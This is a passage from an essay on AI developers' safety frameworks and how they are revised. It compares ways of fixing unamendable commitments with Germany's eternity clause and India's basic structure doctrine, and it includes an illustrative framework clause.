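# Enumerated or implied: how AI developers could fix which safety commitments cannot be amended

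## Safety frameworks, revisions and unamendable commitments

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The developers write these documents themselves and revise them often. Anthropic's policy, for example, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The discussion below focuses on Anthropic and OpenAI.

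Revisions can loosen a framework as well as tighten it. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. OpenAI had promised not to release any model that it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even "critical risk" models if a rival had already released something similar. Neither company's framework appears to have contained anything that prevented these changes.

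Constitutions face a version of this problem, since a parliament with the power to amend could abolish elections or the courts. Some legal systems respond by putting certain principles beyond amendment. Germany and India have done this by opposite methods, and a developer that wanted its commitments to last could in principle use either one.

### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks combine capability thresholds, evaluations and required safeguards. A capability threshold describes something a model can do that calls for stronger precautions. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic will treat another threshold, for automated AI research, as crossed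 if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so a baseline gain of 9× a year would become 81×. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework, uses numbered tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyber offence if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

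Evaluations test how close a model has come to a threshold, but they rarely settle that question alone. OpenAI combines automated tests that measure proxies for dangerous capability with evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators, then makes what it calls a holistic judgement. Anthropic used to attach a specific list of controls to each future level of capability. It came to find such lists too rigid, and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. Much of a modern framework therefore consists of promises to reason in a certain way, which are harder to protect than a number or a date.

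Safeguards are the precautions that a threshold triggers. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards include classifiers that screen for dangerous uses, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against model theft. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

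Frameworks also contain procedural commitments. Anthropic, for instance, promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to let staff report suspected breaches anonymously.

### Who may revise a framework

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from July 8, 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member who oversees the policy) propose changes. The Board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that selects some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

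The Board must consult the Trust before revising the policy, but the Trust cannot veto a revision. This is odd, because the same policy gives the Trust vetoes over other decisions. The Trust must approve the outside reviewers whom Anthropic selects, a power that dates from version 3.2, according to Anthropic's list of versions (2026). It must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rival systems pose the same dangers anyway. But these vetoes exist only in the policy, so as far as the text goes, the Board could remove them over the Trust's objection.

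OpenAI has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. It last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*), and Axios reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was in progress (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The Frontier Governance Framework dates from May 2026 and has its own section on changes. Several senior officers, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership may propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes with its justifications within 30 days. Although the section is titled "Update and approval process", it does not name any body that must approve an update.

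Anthropic publishes revisions by the day they take effect, while OpenAI may publish them up to a month later. Neither company promises a public comment period before a revision takes effect.

Small revisions have both tightened and loosened commitments. In version 3.4, Anthropic committed to disclosing, at a high level, every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also narrowed its promise of fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Both changes may be sensible. A rule against all loosening would have blocked the second change along with bad ones, so drafters of an unamendable core have to choose which commitments to include.

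### What the law requires of a revision

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory keeps a changelog that explains how and why its framework changed, and it notifies the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI's procedure for its Frontier Governance Framework closely follows these duties, including the 30-day deadline and an assessment at least once every 12 months.

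None of these duties prohibits a revision because of its content. Both instruments list subjects that a framework must cover, so a developer that deleted all its provisions on security, for example, would have a compliance problem. Within those subjects, the developer largely decides how much protection to promise. It can promise less next year if it publishes the change and gives a reason, and SB 53 sets no standard for that reason. The AI Office could object that a weakened framework no longer satisfies the Code, but its objection would concern the risk that remains under the new text. The developer's earlier, stronger promise would not be decisive.

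The duties may also not cover the document that people care about most. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. When it announced this newer document, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's definitions in "separate compliance frameworks" outside the RSP. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes the company for this in a list that the blogger thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describing the compliance document as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment.

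If the legal duties apply only to the compliance document, a developer could weaken its more ambitious, voluntary framework without being legally required to publish a justification. Anthropic logs changes to the RSP, but under its own rule, which it can change.

### Commitments that no revision may remove

The amending power is the authority to change a constitution or framework by the procedure it prescribes. At Anthropic, the Board holds this power. An unamendable core is the set of commitments or principles that the holder of the amending power may not remove or deprive of substance.

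A commitment can be very hard to change without being part of an unamendable core. Suppose Anthropic could drop external review of its Risk Reports only with a unanimous Board vote, the Trust's consent and six months' public notice. Dropping it would be slow and embarrassing, but a Board that completed every step would have acted properly. If external review belonged to an unamendable core, the revision would be invalid even if the Board completed every step. An unamendable core therefore needs a reviewer, a person or body that decides whether a revision violates it, as a court does in a state.

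Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has an enumerated core. Its eternity clause, Article 79(3), rules out amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy. A developer that followed Germany would add a clause to its framework naming the commitments that no revision may touch, which might include publishing Risk Reports. A reviewer would still have to interpret the clause, but would start from its words.

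India's constitution contains no such list. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Parliament may amend the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. This core is implied, and later judges have had to infer what it includes from the constitution as a whole. A developer that followed India would not write a list, but would authorize a reviewer to read the whole framework, decide which commitments the rest depends on, and reject a revision that destroyed one of them.

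### Where the constitutional analogy is weak

Constitutional theorists usually defend unamendability by distinguishing the people's power to found a state and adopt its constitution from the limited power to amend, which the people give to parliament. A parliament that used amendments to destroy the constitution would exceed that limited power. An AI developer has no equivalent of the founding people. Anthropic's Board approved the original policy and also approves changes to it, so it is hard to explain why the Board could not remove a commitment it had made.

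In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Reliance is a good reason to keep a promise, but putting these people in the place of the founders would give the commitments a weaker foundation than a founding act. They never adopted the framework, have no agreed way of acting together, and may want different things from it. A developer could instead create the missing separation on purpose, by handing the core to a body that the Board does not control. It would have to do this before either doctrine could apply.

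The reviewer is the other weak point. The government of the day cannot simply replace a constitutional court's judges, but at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps to propose revisions, also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An annual third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, and external reviewers comment on some Risk Reports, but the policy gives neither the task of judging a revision. Anthropic selects the external reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval and to written criteria that exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company.

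A reviewer picked by a company can still disagree with it in public, as the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did with Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models under review was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

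The terms of access still favoured Anthropic, which could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

When a court strikes down an amendment, the old text stays in effect and officials must keep obeying it. But Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" in its announcement of version 3.0 (2026). If a reviewer found a revision to such a framework invalid, the finding would only be published criticism unless a contract, a company charter or a statute gave it legal effect.

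### Whether any developer has tried

No developer appears to have adopted either model as of December 2026. Neither version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a clause making any commitment unamendable. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document", and OpenAI expects its approach to keep evolving. No other developer is known to have declared a commitment unamendable, though reading every framework in force would give stronger evidence.

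Two passages in Anthropic's policy come closest to an unamendable commitment. For its ASL-3 protections, the company says that specifics may change but promises to keep "equally or more robust measures over time". This commits it not to weaken the safeguards, but the Board could delete the sentence by the ordinary procedure. The other passage concerns the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals, where Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it. This is the policy's only restriction on the reasons for a change, but it is an aspiration and covers only the goals, not the policy itself.

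Newer commitments show the same pattern. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Formalizing them would not by itself prevent the company from changing them later. *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (IBTimes UK) reports that the prospectus for the company's stock market listing that month also discussed possible policy updates meant to keep humans in control of AI development, so another revision may come soon.

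Few if any published works apply the eternity clause or the basic structure doctrine to safety frameworks. Lawyers have argued for decades over what the two doctrines mean for states, but any lesson for an AI developer rests on analogy, and no court has tested it.

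## Germany: a written list of principles that cannot be amended

Germany's unamendable core fits into one sentence. Article 79 of the Basic Law sets out how parliament amends the constitution. An amendment needs two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the Länder (the federal states) sit. Under Article 79(3), even those majorities may not pass an amendment that affects:

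- the division of the Federation into Länder,
- the participation of the Länder, in principle, in legislation, or
- the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20.

The items protect less than they first seem to. Germany must have Länder, but no particular Land is protected, and in 1952 three of them merged into what is now Baden-Württemberg. The words "in principle" guarantee the Länder a real part in making federal law but don't fix how large it must be, so parliament was able to cut back the Bundesrat's vetoes in 2006.

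Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, commits the German people to human rights, and binds all three branches of government to the basic rights in the articles that follow. Article 20 describes Germany as a democratic and social federal state. All state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. The article also binds the legislature to the constitution and the other two branches to law and justice.

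### "Articles 1 and 20", not "Articles 1 to 20"

Article 79(3) refers to Articles 1 and 20, not to the articles between them. Articles 2 to 19 contain most of the familiar rights, including free expression, religion, assembly, property, and the privacy of the home and of communications. None of them is on the list. Parliament has rewritten several, and in 1993 it sharply restricted the right to asylum. When the Federal Constitutional Court upheld that change in 1996, it added that parliament could have abolished the right altogether.

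Rights in Articles 2 to 19 get some indirect protection. An amendment to one of them is barred if it would also violate human dignity, which Article 1 protects. The Court decides how far this protection reaches, and this was the central issue in its 2004 case on bugging homes.

The list is also closed, and parliament may not extend it even by amending Article 79(3), according to *Die Ewigkeitsgarantie des Art. 79 Abs. 3 Grundgesetz* (2023), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Most commentators apply the same logic to the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, and conclude that it did not become unamendable when parliament added it to Article 20 in 1968.

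Article 79(3) does not list itself among the principles that cannot be amended, so on a literal reading parliament could repeal it and then abolish democracy. Portugal's parliament did repeal items of its own eternity clause. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reject the literal reading as illogical, since parliament cannot be bound by strict limits and also free to remove them. The argument is persuasive, but it is an inference, so even the German core is partly implied.

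### From a general formula to a list

The drafters had recently seen what a two-thirds majority could do. In March 1933 the Reichstag used the Weimar constitution's amendment procedure to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution.

In August 1948 a committee appointed by the Länder governments met on the island of Herrenchiemsee to draft a new constitution. Weis recounts in *75 Jahre Grundgesetz* that the committee had 26 members and some additional experts, and that its report became the basis for the work of the Parliamentary Council, which began in Bonn on 1 September.

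The minutes show why the delegates distrusted future majorities. According to the extracts in *Diskussionsthemen beim Verfassungskonvent von Herrenchiemsee*, Hermann Brill of Hesse warned that the largest party in Germany was the unorganised party of former National Socialists. The delegates also remembered how the Nazis had stripped the Länder of their independence. The Allies demanded a federal structure and guarantees of individual rights.

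The Herrenchiemsee draft did use a general formula. Its Article 108 barred any motion to amend the constitution that would abolish the "free and democratic basic order". Separate articles dealt with federalism and basic rights. *Synopse*, a side-by-side edition of the draft and the Basic Law, makes it possible to see what changed:

| Subject | Herrenchiemsee draft, 1948 | Basic Law, 1949 |
|---|---|---|
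| Democracy | No motion to abolish the free and democratic basic order (Art. 108) | The principles in Article 20 are unamendable |
| Federalism | Parliament may abandon it if the Bundesrat agrees unanimously (Art. 107) | Division into Länder and their part in legislation are unamendable |
| Basic rights | No motion to abolish them (Art. 21) | Only the principles in Article 1 are unamendable |
| Ordinary amendments | Two thirds of both chambers and a referendum (Art. 106) | Two thirds of both chambers |

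The Parliamentary Council therefore replaced the general formula with a list, which also changed what was protected. Federalism went from very hard to change to unamendable. Basic rights as a group lost their protection against abolition. Article 19(2) of the Basic Law forbids any encroachment on their essence, but that article is not on the list.

The Council also changed when the limit applies. The draft made even a motion for a forbidden amendment inadmissible, and its Article 110 assigned disputes about whether a bill fell under these rules to the Constitutional Court. Under the Basic Law, members of parliament may introduce and debate a forbidden amendment. If they pass it, it is void from the start, but only the Constitutional Court can declare this with binding effect.

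Members of the Council knew that no clause could stop a revolution, but some argued that one could at least keep a revolution from appearing legal. This modest aim is the one that transfers most easily to a company. A developer's written core may not physically prevent the Board from dropping a commitment, but the Board could no longer claim that it had merely followed its own procedure.

### How common such clauses are

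France wrote such a clause before Germany did, declaring its republican form of government unamendable in 1884. *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (Roznai, 2014) studies how an amendment can be unconstitutional and provides the standard figures on how often constitutions rule some amendments out. Of the 742 past and present constitutions Roznai examined, 212, a little over 28 percent, contain or once contained an unamendable provision.

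Constitutional provisions that cannot be amended have become much more common. They appeared in 52 of the 306 constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 (17 percent), 78 of the 286 adopted between 1945 and 1988 (27 percent), and 82 of the 150 adopted between 1989 and 2013 (55 percent).

These figures measure how popular the provisions are and are weak evidence of their effect. The provisions also differ greatly in content, and some protect a state religion or the national territory. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, noted that scholars had paid little attention to the limits of such clauses in countries undergoing a political transition, where drafters find them most attractive.

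### How the Constitutional Court reads the list

**The 1970 wiretapping decision (Klass).** In 1968 parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telecommunications. The amendment allowed statutes to keep surveillance secret from its target and to replace court review with review by a body appointed by parliament, if the surveillance served to protect the constitutional order or the security of the state. The government of Hesse and several lawyers, including the prosecutor Gerhard Klass, challenged the amendment.

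Five of the eight judges upheld the amendment. In their view, Article 79(3) exists to stop anyone, such as a totalitarian movement, from abolishing the substance of the constitution by formally lawful means. They therefore read it as forbidding only "eine prinzipielle Preisgabe" (an abandonment in principle) of the listed principles. On this reading, a principle remains unaffected if parliament respects it in general and departs from it only in a special situation, for evidently proper reasons.

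The majority also reasoned that the list omits Article 19(4), which guarantees access to the courts, and that Article 20 does not contain this right. The judges added that secret surveillance violates human dignity only if it expresses contempt for a person's worth.

The majority limited the government's power by interpreting the amendment to require that the authorities inform the target once doing so would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance, and that the substitute reviewing body be independent. It then struck down the part of the surveillance statute that exceeded these limits.

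The three dissenting judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp, would have held the amendment void. They pointed out that Article 79(3) forbids amendments that "affect" the listed principles, which is a much lower bar than abandoning them. They also thought the clause should prevent gradual erosion. Under the majority's test, parliament could make one justified exception after another while still respecting each principle "in general". The dissenters have the better argument on the wording. The majority's best reply is the practical one that almost any change to the courts or to elections affects a principle in Article 20 in some way.

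**The 2004 decision on acoustic surveillance of homes.** In 1998 parliament amended Article 13, which protects the home, so that investigators could bug the homes of people suspected of very serious crimes. Article 13 is not on the list, but the Court reviewed the amendment under Article 1, which is. It held that human dignity requires a core area of private life, such as confidential conversations with close family, that the state may not monitor however serious the crime. The Court does not weigh this protection against the needs of the investigation.

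Six judges nevertheless upheld the amendment. They reasoned that the amendment, read together with the rest of the constitution, authorised only statutes that respected the core area. They found much of the implementing statute unconstitutional and gave parliament until mid-2005 to repair it. Judges Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt dissented. They considered the amendment itself void and objected that the majority had saved it by adding limits that parliament had not written.

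When an amendment has several possible meanings, the Court generally adopts one that is compatible with Article 79(3). The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite a leading commentary that criticises this practice. It lets the Court enforce the unamendable principles without a direct confrontation, but it also leaves text in the constitution that appears to permit more than it does.

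In its 2009 Lisbon judgment, the Court approved the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union new powers, and the accompanying amendment of the Basic Law. But it held that a related statute gave the Bundestag and Bundesrat too small a role in European decisions. It also read Article 79(3) as protecting Germany's "constitutional identity", which includes its existence as a sovereign state. Under this reading, Parliament may not lead Germany into a European federal state. Only the people could do that, by adopting a new constitution.

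The Court then named areas in which German voters must keep significant influence, including criminal law, the use of force, the main decisions on taxing and spending, social policy, and matters such as schools and family law. Article 79(3) does not include any of these areas or the word "sovereignty". The Court derived the areas from the democratic principle in Article 20, reasoning that elections to the Bundestag mean little if it has nothing important left to decide.

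### No amendment struck down so far

The Court is not known to have struck down any constitutional amendment under Article 79(3). This is well established up to 2024. For 2025 and 2026 it is inferred from the lack of any known report of such a ruling, which would have been major news. Parliament has passed many amendments that the Court could have reviewed. *Änderungen des Grundgesetzes seit 1949* (Menzenbach, Netterscheidt and Kuhn, 2009) lists a 54th amending law by 2009, and parliament has passed more since. In January 2024 the Court upheld a 2017 amendment that allows the Court to exclude anti-constitutional parties from state funding.

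This record has at least two possible explanations. The clause may deter drafters from exceeding its limits, so that proposals to abolish democracy never reach a vote. Or the test in Klass may be so lenient that hardly any amendment could fail it. It is impossible to tell from the record which is right, because Germany since 1949 has not had a majority that wanted to dismantle the constitution.

The clause has still affected the statutes that implement amendments. In 1970 and again in 2004, the Court used it to narrow an amendment and then struck down parts of the statute based on that amendment, which gave people under surveillance real protections. A developer that copied the German model should probably expect its reviewer to seldom reject a revision outright and more often limit how the company may apply it.

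### The case for a list

Defenders of enumeration start from the people's consent. *Book Review*, Duncan's discussion of Roznai's later book, summarises a theory in which the people are the only legitimate author of a constitution. If they wrote the limits on amendment into the text, a court that enforces those limits carries out their decision rather than imposing its own.

The German facts fit this theory imperfectly. Germany held no referendum on the Basic Law in 1949. The Parliamentary Council adopted it on 8 May, and the parliaments of more than two thirds of the Länder ratified it later that month. Yet the original preamble credited the German people in the participating Länder with adopting it, and said they had also acted for those Germans who could not take part. The Social Democrat Carlo Schmid told the Council at the outset that its task differed from that of a national assembly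 elected by a sovereign people. No current member of the Bundestag voted for the list.

Defenders can answer that consent does not need to be renewed in every generation as long as the people can withdraw it. Article 146 allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution by free decision. The theory requires a visible act by someone with the authority to set limits, and the Basic Law was based on such an act, though an imperfect one.

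A second argument for a written list is that it restrains the reviewer. In *Indian Basic Structure Jurisprudence in the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, Nelson (2018) describes how judges in India and Pakistan, which have no such list, strike down amendments that violate "essential features" the judges themselves define. He argues that both courts have treated their own independence as the most important of these features, and that this has raised their power over that of elected politicians. India's court has annulled an amendment that would have increased parliament's role in appointing judges. Indian politicians, including the former finance minister Arun Jaitley, have complained that this doctrine has no basis in the constitution's text and invites judicial overreach (Mondal, *A Tussle between the Constitutional Amendability and the Basic Structure Doctrine*).

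German judges have less room to add principles to the unamendable core. They can interpret "democratic" generously, but they cannot add the right to asylum just because they think it important, as the Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged in 1996.

Finally, a written list means the amender can be held to specific words. Lawyers normally assume that a later rule overrides an earlier one of the same rank, so the idea of an unconstitutional amendment seems paradoxical, as *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* explains. An express clause removes much of the paradox, since parliament never had the power to make the forbidden change. A government that proposed to abolish the Länder could not dispute that the constitution forbids it.

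### The objection that the listed words are abstract

A critic can reply that the contrast with India is mostly superficial. "Human dignity" and "democratic" are among the most contested terms in law. A reader of Article 79(3) in 1949 could not have predicted that it would protect a core of private conversation or bar Germany from joining a European federal state. If judges have to work out what the listed principles contain, they still have discretion, but they use it to interpret principles instead of choosing them.

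The list determines where judges must start but not how far they may go from there, and the Court went a long way in the Lisbon judgment. The text did not make the Court strict either. In Klass, the majority read "affected" as something closer to "abandoned", which made the clause weaker than its wording.

Still, the list has affected the outcome of cases. Its omission of Article 19(4) helped an amendment survive in 1970, and its omission of the right to asylum helped another survive in 1996. In both cases the list limited the Court's power to strike down amendments, as its defenders promise. There is less evidence that it limits the power to amend, which would matter more to a developer's critics.

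Drafters can also reduce the problem by choosing more concrete words, because a safety framework covers a few activities of one company, while a constitution has to cover all of public life for generations. A commitment such as "The company publishes a risk assessment at least every six months" leaves a reviewer little to infer. But concrete commitments become outdated faster than principles.

### An equivalent clause in a safety framework

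The following clause is only an illustration, built by analogy with the German text:

> No revision of this framework may affect (1) the separation between the staff who assess a model's risks and the staff who decide on its release; (2) the participation, in principle, of outside reviewers in those assessments; (3) the principles that the company publishes its assessments and does not release a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable; or (4) this clause. A revision that does so is void, and the earlier text remains in force.

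The separation of staff corresponds to the division into Länder, and the role of outside reviewers corresponds to the Länder's part in legislation. The third item corresponds to the reference to Articles 1 and 20, but it states the principles directly because section numbers could easily become outdated in a document that Anthropic restructures so often. The fourth item makes explicit what the German drafters left implied. A developer might also add the independence of whoever reviews revisions. The German list does not include this, although parliament added further safeguards for the Constitutional Court to the Basic Law in 2024.

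The word "affect" would cause the same argument as in 1970. For example, Anthropic recently narrowed who receives its unredacted Risk Reports. If its old promise to share them with all staff with regular clearance had been on the list, the change would probably survive the majority's test in Klass as a modification for proper reasons, but probably fail under the dissenters' reading. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 is an easier case, because deleting a listed commitment is abandonment on any reading. Drafters should state which test they mean, for instance by writing "abandon" or "weaken", and not leave the choice to the reviewer.

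AI developers could also borrow from the Herrenchiemsee draft's version, which the Parliamentary Council discarded. It would have had the Constitutional Court rule on a revision before it took effect. Review at that stage is more useful to the public than review afterwards, because a company cannot fully undo the release of a dangerous model.

The German ban on additions is harder to judge. It stops a temporary majority from making its preferences permanent, and a Board with the power to add to a developer's list could abuse it in the same way. But the first list will probably omit something important, so a developer may want to allow additions with the consent of a second body.

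The adoption procedure would determine whose consent the clause records. If Anthropic's Board adopted it under the present procedure, only the Board would have consented, and it could later release itself. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to vote for the clause, and the shareholders then wrote it into the company's charter, the clause would record an agreement between bodies with different interests, none of which could claim to be its sole author. Later shareholders would know the limits when they bought their shares.

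Staff, customers, governments and the people exposed to the risks would still not have agreed to anything. They may rely on the clause, but they would have no part in deciding what it lists. The consent argument is therefore a stronger reason to hold the company to its list than to treat the list as complete.

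## India: an unamendable core found by the courts

Article 368 of India's constitution, in force since 1950, lets Parliament amend the text by a two-thirds vote in each House. Changes to certain provisions, such as those on the higher courts and the powers of the states, also need the consent of half the state legislatures. The article exempts no principle from amendment. Since 1973, however, the Supreme Court has struck down amendments, in whole or in part, in at least four cases for damaging the constitution's basic structure, while the German court is not known to have ever done so.

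### Golaknath: a core that rested on the text

The conflict began with land reform. In the early 1950s state governments broke up large estates, landowners sued, and courts struck down some of the laws for violating the right to property. Property was then one of the fundamental rights in Part III of the constitution, along with free speech, equality and religious freedom. Parliament amended the constitution to protect the land laws, and the landowners challenged the amendments under Article 13(2), which forbids the state to make any "law" that takes away or abridges a fundamental right. They argued that an amendment is a law.

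The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1951 and again in *Sajjan Singh v. State of Rajasthan*, reported in 1965, but two of the five judges in Sajjan Singh had doubts. Justice Hidayatullah could not believe that the rights were "the play-things of a special majority". Justice Mudholkar asked whether changing a basic feature of the constitution would be an amendment or would rewrite part of it. He also wondered how to reconcile the power to make such changes with the allegiance that members of Parliament owe to the constitution, in a passage reproduced in *The debate over the true author(s) of the ‘basic structure’ doctrine* on Law and Other Things. He drew on a 1963 ruling from Pakistan, according to The India Forum's *‘Basic Structure’* (2023).

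In the Supreme Court of India's *I. C. Golaknath & Ors. Vs. State of Punjab & Anrs* (1967), six of eleven judges accepted the landowners' reading and held that, from that day on, Parliament could not amend Part III to take away or abridge the rights in it. Earlier amendments remained valid. This core was closer to the German one than to India's current one because it was a definite set of articles that anyone could look up.

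The German legal scholar Dietrich Conrad had already made a broader argument, that the amending power had implied limits, in a 1965 lecture at Benares Hindu University. He had the fall of the Weimar Republic in mind. *Constitutional Ecdysis* (Sinha, 2023) describes how he asked people to imagine Parliament deleting the article protecting life and liberty, abolishing the parliamentary system, or expelling states where the ruling party had lost an election. Article 368 did not expressly rule out such amendments, but Conrad thought the makers of the constitution could not have meant to allow them. In Golaknath, the lawyer M. K. Nambiar argued that Parliament could not destroy the constitution's fundamental structure, but Chief Justice Subba Rao declined to rule on the point.

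The core that Golaknath recognised lasted about four years. In 1970 the Court struck down Indira Gandhi's attempts to nationalise the banks and end payments to India's former princes. She called an early election, won two thirds of the seats, and had Parliament pass the Twenty-fourth Amendment, which provided that Article 13 does not apply to constitutional amendments. Parliament could remove the protection this way because it depended on the wording of Article 13. Germany's Article 79(3), read literally, could also be removed by amendment.

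### Kesavananda: a power to amend is not a power to destroy

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, went to court to protect its land from the state's land reform, and his lawyers used the case to challenge the new amendments. Thirteen judges heard argument for 68 days. On 24 April 1973 they split 7–6, in eleven separate opinions.

In the Supreme Court of India's *Kesavananda Bharati Sripadagalvaru and Ors Vs State of Kerala and Anr* (1973), Chief Justice S. M. Sikri recorded the government's position that, short of repealing the constitution, Parliament could abolish free speech and even replace democracy with one-party rule.

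Justice H. R. Khanna argued that to amend a thing is to change it while it continues to exist. If Parliament replaced the democratic constitution with a hereditary monarchy, nothing would remain of the document it had the power to amend, even if Parliament kept the old title and followed every step in Article 368. The word "amend" implies this limit, so the constitution does not need to state it.

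Sikri thought that "amendment" could have a wide or a narrow meaning and used the rest of the constitution to choose between them. He relied on the Preamble, on the importance the text gives to individual freedom, and on an oddity in Article 368, which requires the states' consent for changing how the President is elected but not for abolishing the office. He took such omissions as evidence that the drafters had not used "amendment" in its widest sense.

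The government had defended an unlimited amending power as the democratic option. Sikri also argued that such a power could be used to end democracy permanently. A party that held two thirds of the seats for a few years could ban its rivals, establish a totalitarian state, and then make the constitution unamendable so that nobody could lawfully undo its work.

Khanna's vote decided the case. Six judges would have protected the substance of the fundamental rights as well as the constitution's main institutions, and six saw no comparable limit. Khanna held that Parliament could amend any fundamental right as long as the basic structure survived. The majority therefore agreed that a core existed, but its members described it differently. Nayak's *The Basic Structure of the Indian Constitution* sets out the lists given by six of them, while Khanna gave examples instead.

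| Judge | Features that Parliament may not destroy |
|---|---|
| Sikri | Supremacy of the constitution; republican and democratic government; secularism; separation of powers; federalism |
| Shelat and Grover | Sikri's five, plus the mandate to build a welfare state and the unity and integrity of the nation |
| Hegde and Mukherjea | Sovereignty of India; democracy; unity of the country; the essentials of individual freedom; the mandate to build a welfare state |
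| Jaganmohan Reddy | Sovereign democratic republic; parliamentary democracy; the three organs of the state |
| Khanna | No list. Parliament could not, for example, create a dictatorship or hereditary monarchy, abolish its own two Houses, or end the secular character of the state |

All seven judges protected democracy. Only Sikri, Shelat and Grover named federalism, which comes first in the German list. Their lists were examples, and the Court remained free to add to them. In *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994), a nine-judge bench treated both federalism and secularism as basic features.

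Judges could agree on a basic feature and still disagree about what it included. In 1975 the Court applied the doctrine to an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. Khanna held that democracy includes free and fair elections. A. N. Ray, by then Chief Justice, accepted that democracy was a basic feature but denied that free and fair elections were.

The Court's rulings on the amendments in Kesavananda were more moderate than its theory. It overruled Golaknath, upheld the Twenty-fourth Amendment, and upheld a clause that replaced the owner's right to "compensation" for seized property with a right to an "amount". Sikri accepted this clause only after narrowing it, much as the German judges had narrowed the wiretapping amendment in 1970. He reasoned that the amount must bear some rational relation to the property, so the state could not take a gold brick and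 pay the price of an ordinary one.

The majority struck down one part of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. The new Article 31C shielded laws that aimed to redistribute wealth from challenges based on equality, free speech and several other rights. It also barred courts from asking whether a law that declared this aim really served it. The judges removed that bar. Had it stayed, a legislature could have shielded almost any law by adding the declaration.

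The government responded to the judgment within days by making Ray, one of the dissenters, Chief Justice. It passed over Shelat, Hegde and Grover, who were senior to him and had voted with the majority. In late 1975 Ray convened a new thirteen-judge bench to reconsider Kesavananda, but he dissolved it after two days of argument and the ruling stood.

### Minerva Mills: Parliament declares its power unlimited

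In 1976, during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government had suspended civil liberties and jailed many of its opponents, Parliament tried to settle the matter by adding two clauses to Article 368 through the Forty-second Amendment. Clause 4 barred the courts from questioning any constitutional amendment. Clause 5 declared, "for the removal of doubts", that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend.

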